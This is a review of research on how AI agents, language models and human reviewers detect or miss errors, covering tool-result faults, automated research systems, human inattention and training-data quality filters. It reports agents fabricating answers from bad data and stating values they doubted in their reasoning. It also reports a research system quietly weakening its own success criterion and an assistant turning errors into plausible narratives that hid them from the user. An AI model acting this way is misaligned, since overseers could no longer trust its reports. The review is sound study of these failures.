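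Some of these errors can't be detected from the content. If a stock price is 20% too high and the agent has no other source, it has no reason to doubt the price, and Kraishan's experiment doesn't separate such cases from ones with visible clues. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) removed evidence from tool results and had a person judge whether the right answer could still be recovered from what remained. The person judged it at least partly recoverable in 68% of 60 cases, while at least one model succeeded in 34% of all 144 cases. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and "partly recoverable" is a generous standard, but it suggests that agents miss some errors for lack of information and others despite having it.

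How a result arrives also matters, at least for calculations. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong arithmetic outputs, either through a tool call or in the user's message. The models adopted the outputs 40.2% of the time when they came from a tool call and 1.8% of the time when they appeared in the user's message. Models may give more weight to tool results in arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the models that called a tool were also instructed to use it and the two conditions differed in other respects. For search results and document summaries, the source made little difference.

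### Bad data accepted on first contact

In runs with permanent faults, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers in 20.7% of cases when they retried a visibly failing call once or not at all, but in 7.0% when they retried it three or more times. The agents that kept retrying mostly ended by reporting the failure. When the tool returned truncated or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the data the first time it sees them and bases its answer on them.

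The retry counts show only a correlation, and they partly reflect the type of fault, because a truncated result gives an agent no failure to retry. An experiment that kept the task, tool and timing the same and changed only what the tool returned provides better evidence. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty but valid result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the message, but the rate for Llama 8B, the weakest model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

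A pass rate computed from 600 replies when another 400 are missing has the same problem as the truncated sales table. The rate is correct for the data that arrived, so an agent that recomputes it from those data will get the same result. The agent could detect the missing data by checking information from outside the calculation, such as the expected number of rows or replies.

Running the tool again often wouldn't have helped either. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, a repeated call to a truncated source returned degraded data again. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, the tool applied the same wrong factor every time within a problem. Nearly every model in that test made more tool calls when the output was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that many agents suspected something. But the second call returned the same wrong number, which appeared to confirm the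 first. Repeating a measurement protects against random errors, such as a network timeout, but it can make a systematic error look better supported than it is.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Models sometimes question a wrong value in their reasoning but still give it to the user. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning text from runs in which models adopted a plausible wrong value. In arithmetic, the larger Qwen3 thinking model mentioned a conflict or a suspicious result in 96% of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 64%. For the smaller model, the figures were 88% and 73%. The larger model's final answers included a warning in 12 of 173 runs, and the smaller model's included none in 355.

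Most of the other models also rarely warned about the tool. Across search and arithmetic, 4.2% of the final answers with wrong content included such a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

It is less clear how common this hidden doubt is outside Qwen3. For GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and often even those were missing. A conflict appeared in 4% to 15% of the summaries for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, but a summary could easily leave out a passing doubt. The label for a conflict also covered remarks about rounding and formatting. A model's written reasoning also may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

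Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models, recorded just after a tool had returned a number. The classifiers distinguished correct from altered numbers almost perfectly. They may have relied on superficial signs, such as unusual digits, so this doesn't prove that the models represented the number as wrong. It does show that the activations contained information that could separate the two, so lack of information can't fully explain why agents act on wrong numbers.

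Agents may act on wrong values partly because they default to giving a definite number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that received an explicit warning with a suspect result. Their stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, but about 70% of their answers were still wrong. The share was much lower when the prompt specifically allowed the answer "cannot be determined".

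Kraishan's data also suggest that objecting to a result makes less difference than one would hope. The agent reached the expected end state in 55.6% of runs in which it treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of runs in which it didn't. Among runs with the same type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, but the link weakened once the comparison also held the model fixed. Recovery here means that files, bookings and so on ended up as they did in a run without faults, so an agent could recover and still tell the user the wrong fuel level.

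An automated gate that reads only an agent's final number would miss any doubts the agent recorded before reaching it.

### Does explicit reasoning help?

On this the three studies disagree.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reasoning models and instruct models from three families | Whether the agent's words treated a faulty result as a problem | 9.3 points less often |
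| Yang and colleagues | Thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3, in two sizes | Whether a plausible wrong value appeared in the final answer | 3 to 19 points less often, depending on size and tool |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The same four agents with and without written reasoning before each action | Whether the final answer asserted a wrong or unsupported result | 8.3 points less often |

Kraishan's result counts against reasoning, since the reasoning agents missed more faults, while the other two results favour it. The results conflict most for Qwen3. In Kraishan's experiment, the Qwen3 reasoning model treated faults as problems 16.6 points less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, the largest difference among the three families. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3 adopted wrong search results in 63.1% of cases with thinking and 81.9% without.

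The difference in measurement could explain part of this. Kraishan's method counts an agent as having noticed a fault only if it wrote that it had. A reasoning model that privately worked out that a value was wrong but said nothing would count as having missed it. Yang and colleagues found Qwen3 thinking models doing something close to that. Such a model might also drop the bad value without comment, which would be a failure in Kraishan's study but a success in Yang and colleagues' study.

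The studies also made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same model with and without written reasoning before it acted. Kraishan compared reasoning models with instruct models, which may differ in other ways because of their training. The prompt told all of them to work step by step, so the instruct models reasoned too. Kraishan's 9.3-point figure covers both loud and silent faults, whereas the table's figures from Yang and colleagues cover only silent ones. Kraishan's evidence is also uneven across the three pairs of models. The difference for Claude disappeared in one of two analyses, and the DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

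The two studies that graded final answers are a better guide to whether a wrong value gets through, and they suggest that reasoning reduces the problem but falls far short of removing it. The larger Qwen3 still adopted 57.7% of plausible wrong search results with thinking switched on. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, reasoning cut fabrication on truncated data from 52% to 38% but left the share of correct answers across all faults unchanged. Reasoning therefore led the agent to admit failure in some cases where it would otherwise have given a confident wrong answer, which is useful if a person or a program acts on that answer. But for an operator who relies on the agent to flag suspicious values, Kraishan's result is more relevant, and it gives no reason to prefer the reasoning model. Kraishan also found that reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often after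 a fault but recovered no more often, so a change of action doesn't necessarily show that the agent noticed the fault.

### From tool results to filters and gates

The agents in these experiments answered questions, summarised documents, did arithmetic and completed simulated office tasks. None was in charge of a live data filter or a release gate. An agent that reads a pass rate from an evaluation harness is also relying on a tool's output, so there is good reason to expect similar mistakes, but the percentages may differ. An agent with a log, earlier scores and time to investigate has more to compare a value with than one that sees a single search result. But a wrong score can be harder to catch than a wrong sum, because an agent can often redo the arithmetic itself, whereas finding the true score means repeating the evaluation.

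The percentages also apply only once a fault has occurred. They don't measure how often, in ordinary use, a search engine or an evaluation harness returns a wrong value without reporting an error.

Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and the two Llama models date from 2024. Kaynar and colleagues used the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 to grade the answers but didn't test it as an agent. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. The four more capable models still adopted about half of the wrong search results they received. The newest models may have different error rates, but they may still have the same problem.

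### Anomalies missed in automated research

Some less controlled evidence comes from systems that do real work. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents plan experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results, while other agents audit and review the work. The system's developers report their own observations from using it in more than ten scientific fields over three months. They don't measure how many anomalies the agents caught or missed, so their examples show what can happen but not how often.

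In one robotics project, a control program ran 1,280 test episodes without touching the object it was supposed to handle. The system recorded every episode as completed normally and detected no problem. In other cases, videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on nothing, but the agents treated the runs as valid. In another case, the training loss, a measure of error that should fall as a model learns, dropped from 0.37 to 0.09. The agents reported this as learning, although the robot's success rate was still zero.

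In these cases, unlike that of a corrupted search result, the contrary evidence was already in the project's files. A second number, or one of the videos, would have been enough to cast doubt on the value. Sun, Ren and colleagues attribute such failures to agents having no internal model of what a normal result looks like. That seems too sweeping given the Qwen3 models that wrote down the correct value and then reported the wrong one. The robotics agents may have failed for either reason, and observations alone are not enough to tell which.

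Agents also explained anomalies away. In one case, a search algorithm performed badly because its reward had been inverted, so it explored the worst option at every step. Asked for the cause, the agent gave a coherent explanation based on how the algorithm explored, but never inspected the reward values. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a related failure in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Although the system had 4,286 automated tests, its language model sometimes turned errors into fluent, plausible text that hid them from the user. The study covers a single system, but the failure matters because it removes the one advantage agents had in the experiments, which was their ability to recognise explicit errors.

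In some of the *AGON* examples, the system also changed the standard itself. When an algorithm kept failing, the system accepted a tracking error of five metres, and in one case the success rate rose from zero to 100% because the system had quietly weakened the definition of success. This is equivalent to lowering a release gate's threshold until the model passes. The delivery systems that Barnes and colleagues examined let only people make such changes, but in a research project where agents write both the experiment and its success criterion, the changes need no human approval unless someone adds that requirement.

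## How human reviewers find anomalies, compared with software

A person can draw on information that the pipeline doesn't take into account. For example, they might doubt last night's score of 82% because they remember that a much better model scored only 79% last month. *A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) describes noticing something in data as comparing it with a mental background of expectations, and adds that scientists with different backgrounds may find different patterns in the same dataset. A language model learns many general expectations in training, but it doesn't have last month's scores unless someone supplies them.

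A person can also look at what a system finally delivers, such as the message that reaches a customer, whereas many automatic tests examine single components. People can question the measurement itself too, which is usually outside the job an agent is given. The evidence is mixed on whether people use these advantages.

### Failures that a reader found while the tests passed

The strongest figures in favour of human review come from Wu's study of the personal assistant with 4,286 automated tests, which sends its owner digests and alerts through chat apps. Wu counted 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which a failure reached the live system, every automatic indicator stayed green for a time, and a full analysis of the causes followed. Someone reading the output as an ordinary user caught roughly 70% of them, often from mundane clues such as a digest that looked shallow, a message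 that arrived in two windows, or a previous day's analysis that never came. The tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 checks of the system's own operating rules kept passing through most of the incidents.

In one incident, a nightly job used a language model to collect noteworthy items from about 290 notes and then analyze what the items had in common. A malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job's logging function printed that message to the same output channel as its results, so the calling script stored it as a finding. By the second stage, the store was full of error messages. When asked to find themes in them, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine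 digest.

The crisis never happened, but every component had worked as designed and no test failed. A reader could have doubted the digest without knowing anything about character encoding, because a real crisis of that kind would have been in the news, which a test of one component has no access to. The most important of the safeguards Wu added was a small change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

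People could also miss failures when they read the output. When a weekly review job failed to reach its model, it sent out leftover headings instead of a review, which looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operators' investigation tools also lacked the necessary permissions and returned nothing, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal.

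Wu also asked whether the rule checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have prevented it. They would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks that the operators added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from happening again. So on this system, people found most of the new kinds of failure, and software was good at stopping known kinds from recurring.

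The operators also tried to automate the reader's job. A language model now reviews the previous day's output, and it has found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself. It also wrongly reported that a message was truncated.

The study shows that a reader can find faults that thousands of tests miss, but the 70% may not hold anywhere else. Wu calls the shares qualitative, and the study includes only failures that the automatic checks had missed. The tests' share is therefore close to zero by selection, and the figures can't show how people and tests compare on all failures. The study also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet and the reader's false alarms. The "people" were essentially one person, who designed and owns the system and set aside half an hour a week to read its output. Wu concedes that this operator may be unusually attentive. The operator and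 an AI collaborator, Claude, classified the incidents without independent checking, and Claude also drafted the paper under the operator's supervision.

### Missing what is in plain view

In an experiment that Yanai and Lercher recount, people watch a video and count the passes made by the basketball team in white. Halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into the scene and beats their chest. About half of the viewers don't notice, although hardly anyone misses the gorilla when watching without a task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Jurassic Mark* (2021), a study of shapes hidden in charts, cites a finding that the viewers who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it.

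Experts also miss anomalies when they are looking for something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a study in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules (small growths) failed to report a cartoon gorilla the size of a matchbox, many after looking directly at it. The gorilla has no medical meaning, but the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments that used relevant findings, such as a large breast mass. Shin also cites a study in which being asked to rule out melanoma misled ophthalmologists, and 11 of 12 missed signs of iron toxicity.

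Experience may make reviewers more likely to miss anomalies. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They regard this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out details irrelevant to the comparison. That defence is fair for fingerprints, where the gorilla had almost no bearing on the match, but it works less well for evaluation scores. A reviewer who checks only whether 82 exceeds 80 can filter out the 400 timeouts, which determine whether the score of 82 is meaningful.

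### A gorilla in a dataset

Yanai and Lercher tested whether the same thing happens in data analysis. They invented a dataset of body mass indexes and one day's step counts for 1,786 people. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. Some students were asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to report any other conclusions. The rest were asked only what they could conclude. Missing the gorilla mattered for the analysis because, as the commentary *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* points out, data with that shape invalidate any calculation of correlation.

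Nine of the 14 students with the open question (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure of 4.8 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the success rates is about 2.4. The experiment was also so small that one fewer success among the students with the open question would have raised the P value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the hypotheses had no effect) from 0.034 to about 0.076.

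The students failed differently from the radiologists. Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because they could answer their questions without a plot. Similarly, a release reviewer can confirm that a score is above the threshold without opening the replies.

### Hidden patterns and language models

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes an informal repeat of the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only the open question. Both models plotted the data, reported averages and discussed the weak relationship between steps and body mass index, but neither mentioned a gorilla. After receiving the plot as an image, GPT-4o called it an accidental "artistic pattern", and Claude concluded from the bands and curves that the data were probably artificial. That conclusion would have been enough to filter out the data without recognising the gorilla, but Claude reached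 it only after repeated requests to look. In another informal test, *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, OpenAI's data analysis tool drew the plot without commenting on it and reported a highly significant difference between men and women.

These are single conversations with old models, so they can't be compared with the students' 64%. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) ran a larger test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They secretly altered well-known datasets in 11 ways and asked each model three times to plot the data and describe the result. In one dataset they reversed the horsepower figures, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. All three models gave answers describing the usual relationship, the opposite of what the plot showed.

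The models did better on 13 less familiar datasets whose labels only suggested a relationship. One dataset showed almost no link between hours of study and exam scores, apart from a group with very high marks at 20 to 25 hours. Couch and Altman put the models' chance of spotting that sort of irregularity at about 50%. They believe a typical data scientist would do better, but they didn't test any data scientists. Changing the prompt made little difference to the models' performance.

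Outside expectations expose an anomaly only if the observer compares them with the data, as the horsepower result illustrates. Knowing that powerful cars use more fuel should make an observer question that plot. The models' answers repeated that knowledge instead of describing what the plot showed.

Shin ran the closest equivalent of the radiology experiments. Each of 64 short written descriptions of scans included a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When prompted for all significant findings, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When prompted for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The nodule work-ups were mostly complete, so the models would have scored well on a test that graded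 only those.

The models also missed objects in images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the same four models to count pairs of ribs. The two GPT models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. The omission rates in the counting task, 46% to 100%, are similar to those in the human studies, but those studies used different images, objects and tasks.

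Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by pointing out that the people who missed the gorilla were too, having been told to count passes. The consequence for a patient is the same, but the cause may differ, because a model may have detected the finding and left it out of its answer to a narrow request, whereas those viewers never noticed the gorilla. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have weighed whether to leave it out. In a smaller set of 24 descriptions, it reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of cases despite narrow instructions, once calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". GPT-5, a reasoning model, never reported the second finding under narrow instructions, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for the ordinary work-up request. Two language models graded all these answers, with spot checks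 by Shin.

A second reader with a broader question helped. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of GPT-4o mini's 24 narrow reports, along with the original description, and asked it to look for critical omissions. It found all the omissions, but it also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no second finding. At that false-alert rate, if 1% of real scans had a second finding, only about one alert in 13 would be correct.

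### Accepting the answer on the screen

People also miss errors because someone or something has already given them an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under both labels, physicians who received inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice.

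The 40% combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. The similar result under both labels suggests that they deferred to advice in general, not to machines in particular. In a release process, then, a person who reads an agent's verdict before looking at the evidence isn't an independent check on it. Shin adds that the two weaknesses can compound when a model leaves something out because its task is narrow, and the person who trusts the model has no reason to look for it.

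### Failures that a person passed and software flagged

In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found evidence against relying on human review at Amazon. They examined two agents that query databases to answer questions about demand forecasts and delivery times. For each agent, a domain expert labelled 36 recorded cases as passing or failing on five criteria, and colleagues reviewed the ambiguous ones. Three evaluation harnesses then graded the same cases. In nine cases, a harness flagged a failure where a human reviewer had recorded a pass, and the reviewer agreed with the harness on a second look.

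Five of the nine were database queries that ran without error and returned correct results, but used the wrong rule for selecting a section of the data. A person looking only at the output would have seen nothing wrong. The LLM judge had the full query and a written guide to the correct patterns. People had supplied the knowledge in the guide, but the judge applied it to every query.

In the other four, the agent misread the direction of a measure of forecast calibration and reported "well-calibrated" when the forecasts were consistently too low. The reviewer didn't know the measure well and accepted the agent's interpretation. This looks like automation bias, although Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to measure it.

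After the corrections, 33 of the 72 cases counted as failures. The reviewers had originally found 24 of them, or 73%. The best harness, an LLM judge with access to the complete record of each agent's actions, found 30, or 91%, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 39 good cases. But this comparison favours the harness, because its disagreements with the reviewers helped determine which labels were changed. An error that both the reviewers and the harnesses missed would still count as a pass. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results without the nine failures that the reviewers had missed, and the harness still found 88% of the rest. This partly addresses the concern about circularity, but it can't give a fair score for the reviewers, because they had already found every remaining failure.

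Accuracy depended heavily on access to information. An LLM judge that saw mainly the agents' written answers found 29 of the 33 failures but wrongly flagged 19 of the 39 good cases. A tool based on simple text comparison flagged all 72 cases, so it was useless for telling failures from good cases. On repeated runs with identical input, judges of the same type as the best harness gave the same verdict every time in only 82% of cases on average, and Zhang and colleagues advise against letting such judges approve or block releases automatically.

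Six automatically generated test questions also exposed a bug that manual spot checks had missed. For some products, the agent wrote a query that the database accepted but that matched no rows, then told the user there were no data. A user who knew that one of those products was selling well would have had good reason to doubt the reply, but spot checks cover only a few queries.

### Planted errors and enormous errors

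Software with a good guide can outdo a hurried person, but a language model can also be a very poor reviewer. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of details and findings that a person had recorded from ten publications against the publications themselves. After the researchers planted 39 errors in the table, the model found two: one of ten wrong dates and one of four random sentences. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's objective and didn't notice that the contents of whole columns and rows had been swapped. In some cases it confirmed a false entry and cited a page number for it.

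On the original table, in which a second person had found no significant errors, the model proposed 53 corrections or additions, and the researcher who had made the table judged 12 of them potentially useful. Yet the model detected only 5% of the planted errors. The method may have made the task harder, because the model had to check a batch of publications with a single prompt. Newer models might do much better. No person was tested on the same planted errors, so the 5% can't be compared with a human rate.

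An average score can also hide how large the worst errors are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 attempt a 2016 statistics competition. Without seeing the data, entrants had to write one script to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 datasets. The model wrote 20 scripts, and Perrett and colleagues compared them with entries that included nine from teams of statisticians with doctorates.

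Three scripts crashed, which made their failure obvious. Of the 17 that ran, eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries. Five had typical errors that ranged from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome, when an effect of 0.8 already counts as large. These errors came from subtle mistakes in method, such as giving some observations the wrong weight.

One of the two worst scripts scored very well on coverage. Close to 95% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, as they should, but only because the intervals were 75 billion standard deviations wide on average. An automated check that tested only coverage would have approved the script, while anyone who looked at the estimates would have rejected it at once.

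This experiment tested writing an analysis, not reviewing one, and the model could not look at its results and correct its script. Teams had also chosen which human entries to submit, while nobody had selected among the model's 20 scripts. Even so, the scripts varied widely enough that it is risky to run a model once and use the result without looking at it.

### What each kind of reviewer catches and misses

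| Reviewer | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading the finished product | New kinds of failure that make the output odd, thin or absent | Plausible output, and errors that leave the output unchanged | Wu; Zhang and colleagues |
| Person with a narrow question | What the question asks about | Conspicuous things outside the question, even with expertise | Yanai and Lercher; the medical studies that Shin cites |
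| Person who sees an answer first | Not measured separately | Mistakes in the answer, especially on unfamiliar subjects | The X-ray experiment that Shin cites; Zhang and colleagues |
| Fixed tests and rules | Known faults that come back | Kinds of fault that nobody anticipated | Wu |
| LLM judge with a full record and a written guide | Breaches of the guide, including some that people overlook | A minority of failures, and its verdicts can change between runs | Zhang and colleagues |
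| Language model with a narrow task | What the task asks about | Other serious findings, though this varies greatly between models | Shin |
| Language model checking or describing data | Summary statistics, and some odd patterns when asked to look again | Trends that contradict expectations, and planted errors | Couch and Altman; Stewart-Evans and colleagues |
| Agent using a tool's result | Explicit error messages | Plausible wrong values | Kraishan |

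Readers can't use the table to rank the reviewers, because its rows come from different tasks. None of these studies gave people and current models the same planted faults, information and amount of time. The experiments that altered agents' tool results had no human participants, so they don't show whether a person would have questioned a stock price that was 20% too high.

Some existing study designs could be used to compare human reviewers with software with little change. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A language model could read the same four reports under the same instructions. A fair comparison would also need reports without errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything will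 find every planted error.

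## Filtering training data by a quality score

Developers train language models on text that programs collect from the web, much of it spam, boilerplate or badly formatted. RedPajama-V2, one public collection, contains 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), too many for people to read. Developers often use a classifier to score each document and discard those that score too low. The pipelines behind GPT-3, PaLM and the Llama models all included such a step. The score determines which documents a model learns from, but nobody checks the individual decisions or looks at the discarded documents.

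### From reference documents to a filtered dataset

The developers first need examples of good text. They can choose a reference set they trust, such as Wikipedia articles, books, or questions and answers written for training chat assistants. Or they can have a large language model grade a sample of web pages. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, had a Llama 3 model grade pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page gets its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, its third for being coherent and relevant to a school curriculum, and its fifth only if it is outstanding.

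Running a large model on a whole web crawl would cost too much, so the developers train a small classifier to imitate the large model's grades, or to tell the reference documents from ordinary web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical classifier of the second kind. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then converts that list into a score between 0 and 1, after training on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages.

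The pipeline then scores each document in the crawl and keeps those above a threshold. The threshold may be a fixed grade, such as 3 out of 5, or the score that keeps a chosen share of the documents, such as the top 10%. The developers train their language model on the documents that remain.

### What the score measures

When a classifier learns from a reference set, its score estimates the chance that a document came from that set and not from the crawl. A perfect classifier would give

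score = r / (r + w)

where r is how common that type of document is in the reference set and w is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both. Their score is 0.5. If worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference set but only 0.01% of the crawl, their score is 0.99. The filter prefers the physics problems, even though the reference set contains ten times as many recipes. A document therefore scores well partly for being unlike the rest of the web.

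Anything that distinguishes the classifier's two training sets can raise the score, including headings and markup, though developers take the score to mean quality. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French text. A model trained on the text it selected had higher average benchmark accuracy than one trained on text selected by a classifier trained on French. The first classifier had evidently learned something that carries over between languages, but Turki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this was meaning or formatting that the reference sets share in every language.

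### Higher benchmark results without a closer match

Filtering is usually said to work because it finds web pages resembling the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this in a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion* (October 2025). They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2. With most reference sets, stricter selection gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

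If the usual explanation were right, the same models should also have become better at predicting the reference text. With most reference sets, they improved at first and then got worse as the filtering became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filtering produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The exception was ARC-Easy itself. When it was the reference set, the models improved steadily on both measures.

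The formula for the score explains the pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts by score. As they made the filter stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. So even within the reference set, the filter favours the text least typical of the web. The highest-scoring part also happened to be the closest to the science questions. A different method, which tries to reproduce the whole reference set, had the opposite result with a general-purpose reference set. Models predicted that set's text better but did worse on the questions.

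In another experiment, strict filtering of web text beat loose filtering. A first filter chose the top 20% of a crawl, which became the reference set that a second filter learned from. A model trained on the top 1% from the second round reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the reference set. Because a filter chose the reference set, the result is little evidence that filtered text can beat text that people have curated.

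Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. A model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should predict even the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does. Datasets with different shares of randomly shuffled documents mostly passed, but datasets selected by a quality classifier didn't. The test is demanding, since a good physics textbook may not help a model predict forum posts. Failing it shows only that the score isn't a general scale from worse to better, not that the selected text is bad. They conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text and by making the data more similar to benchmark questions.

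### The same facts in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether presentation alone can change a filter's decision. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, a large web collection, in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and change only style and formatting. Three classifiers that grade educational value then scored both versions of each document.

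| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Reworded documents that passed a threshold of 3 after scoring 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its breakdown by classifier gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral, so 6% is the safer figure. With a stricter threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still let through about 1% of the reworded documents.

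Rewriting a customer's review of a cup of tea as an encyclopedia entry about "a notable cup of tea" raised its quality score from 0.52 to 2.76, although readers would learn nothing new from it. Rewriting a lesson plan on binary code in the same style hardly changed its score, which was already 4.17.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Rewording the documents raised the average score in all 26. The original documents' scores also varied by subject, with science among the highest, so a threshold of 3 or 4 heavily overrepresents some subjects in the filtered data. A developer who wants a model for a low-scoring subject may lose much of the relevant text.

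Some of the increase may be deserved, because the grading criteria reward clear and organised writing. *Recycling the Web* (2025) had a language model improve web documents of moderate quality and added the results to high-quality web text. Models trained on the combination did better than models trained on the high-quality text alone. But that language model could improve the content, whereas Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz allowed only changes of form. They didn't train any models on the reworded documents, so their experiment shows that the classifiers respond to style but not how much damage this does.

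Part of the problem comes from the language model whose grades the classifier was trained to predict. Three people graded each of 100 documents using the same criteria as Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewording. The graders were also master's students, not teachers. If the model overscored every document by the same amount, the error would affect which documents pass a fixed threshold of 3, but not which ones rank in the top 10%.

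### What filtering gains

Despite these faults, filtered data usually train better models than unfiltered data at the sizes researchers test. Turki and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens each. In Chinese, average accuracy rose from 40.2% without filtering to 41.9% with a Chinese classifier and 42.4% with a multilingual one. In Spanish, it rose from 36.4% without filtering to 37.5% with a Spanish classifier and 38.6% with a multilingual one. They also cite earlier work in which FineWeb-Edu matched a much larger unfiltered dataset with a tenth of the tokens. Such a large reduction in tokens is a strong reason to filter, even with a score that partly measures style.

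Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filters move data towards the benchmarks, so benchmark gains don't fully answer their criticism. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese dataset filtered by fixed rules, provides evidence about the removed documents, which a benchmark score for the final model doesn't. Its developers measured how well four language models could predict documents that each rule had removed. Documents removed by the two general quality filters were harder to predict than those that remained, as one would expect of garbled text. The measure is imperfect, because repetitive pages are easy to predict but useless, and an unusual but excellent page could be hard to predict.

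The best threshold also depends on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a collection. Keeping the top 3% gave the best results with little computing power, but lighter filtering did better as computing power grew. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better with the whole of a small pool of about 670 million tokens than with any of five filtered versions. A team that tunes its threshold on small models may therefore discard too much data when it trains a large one.

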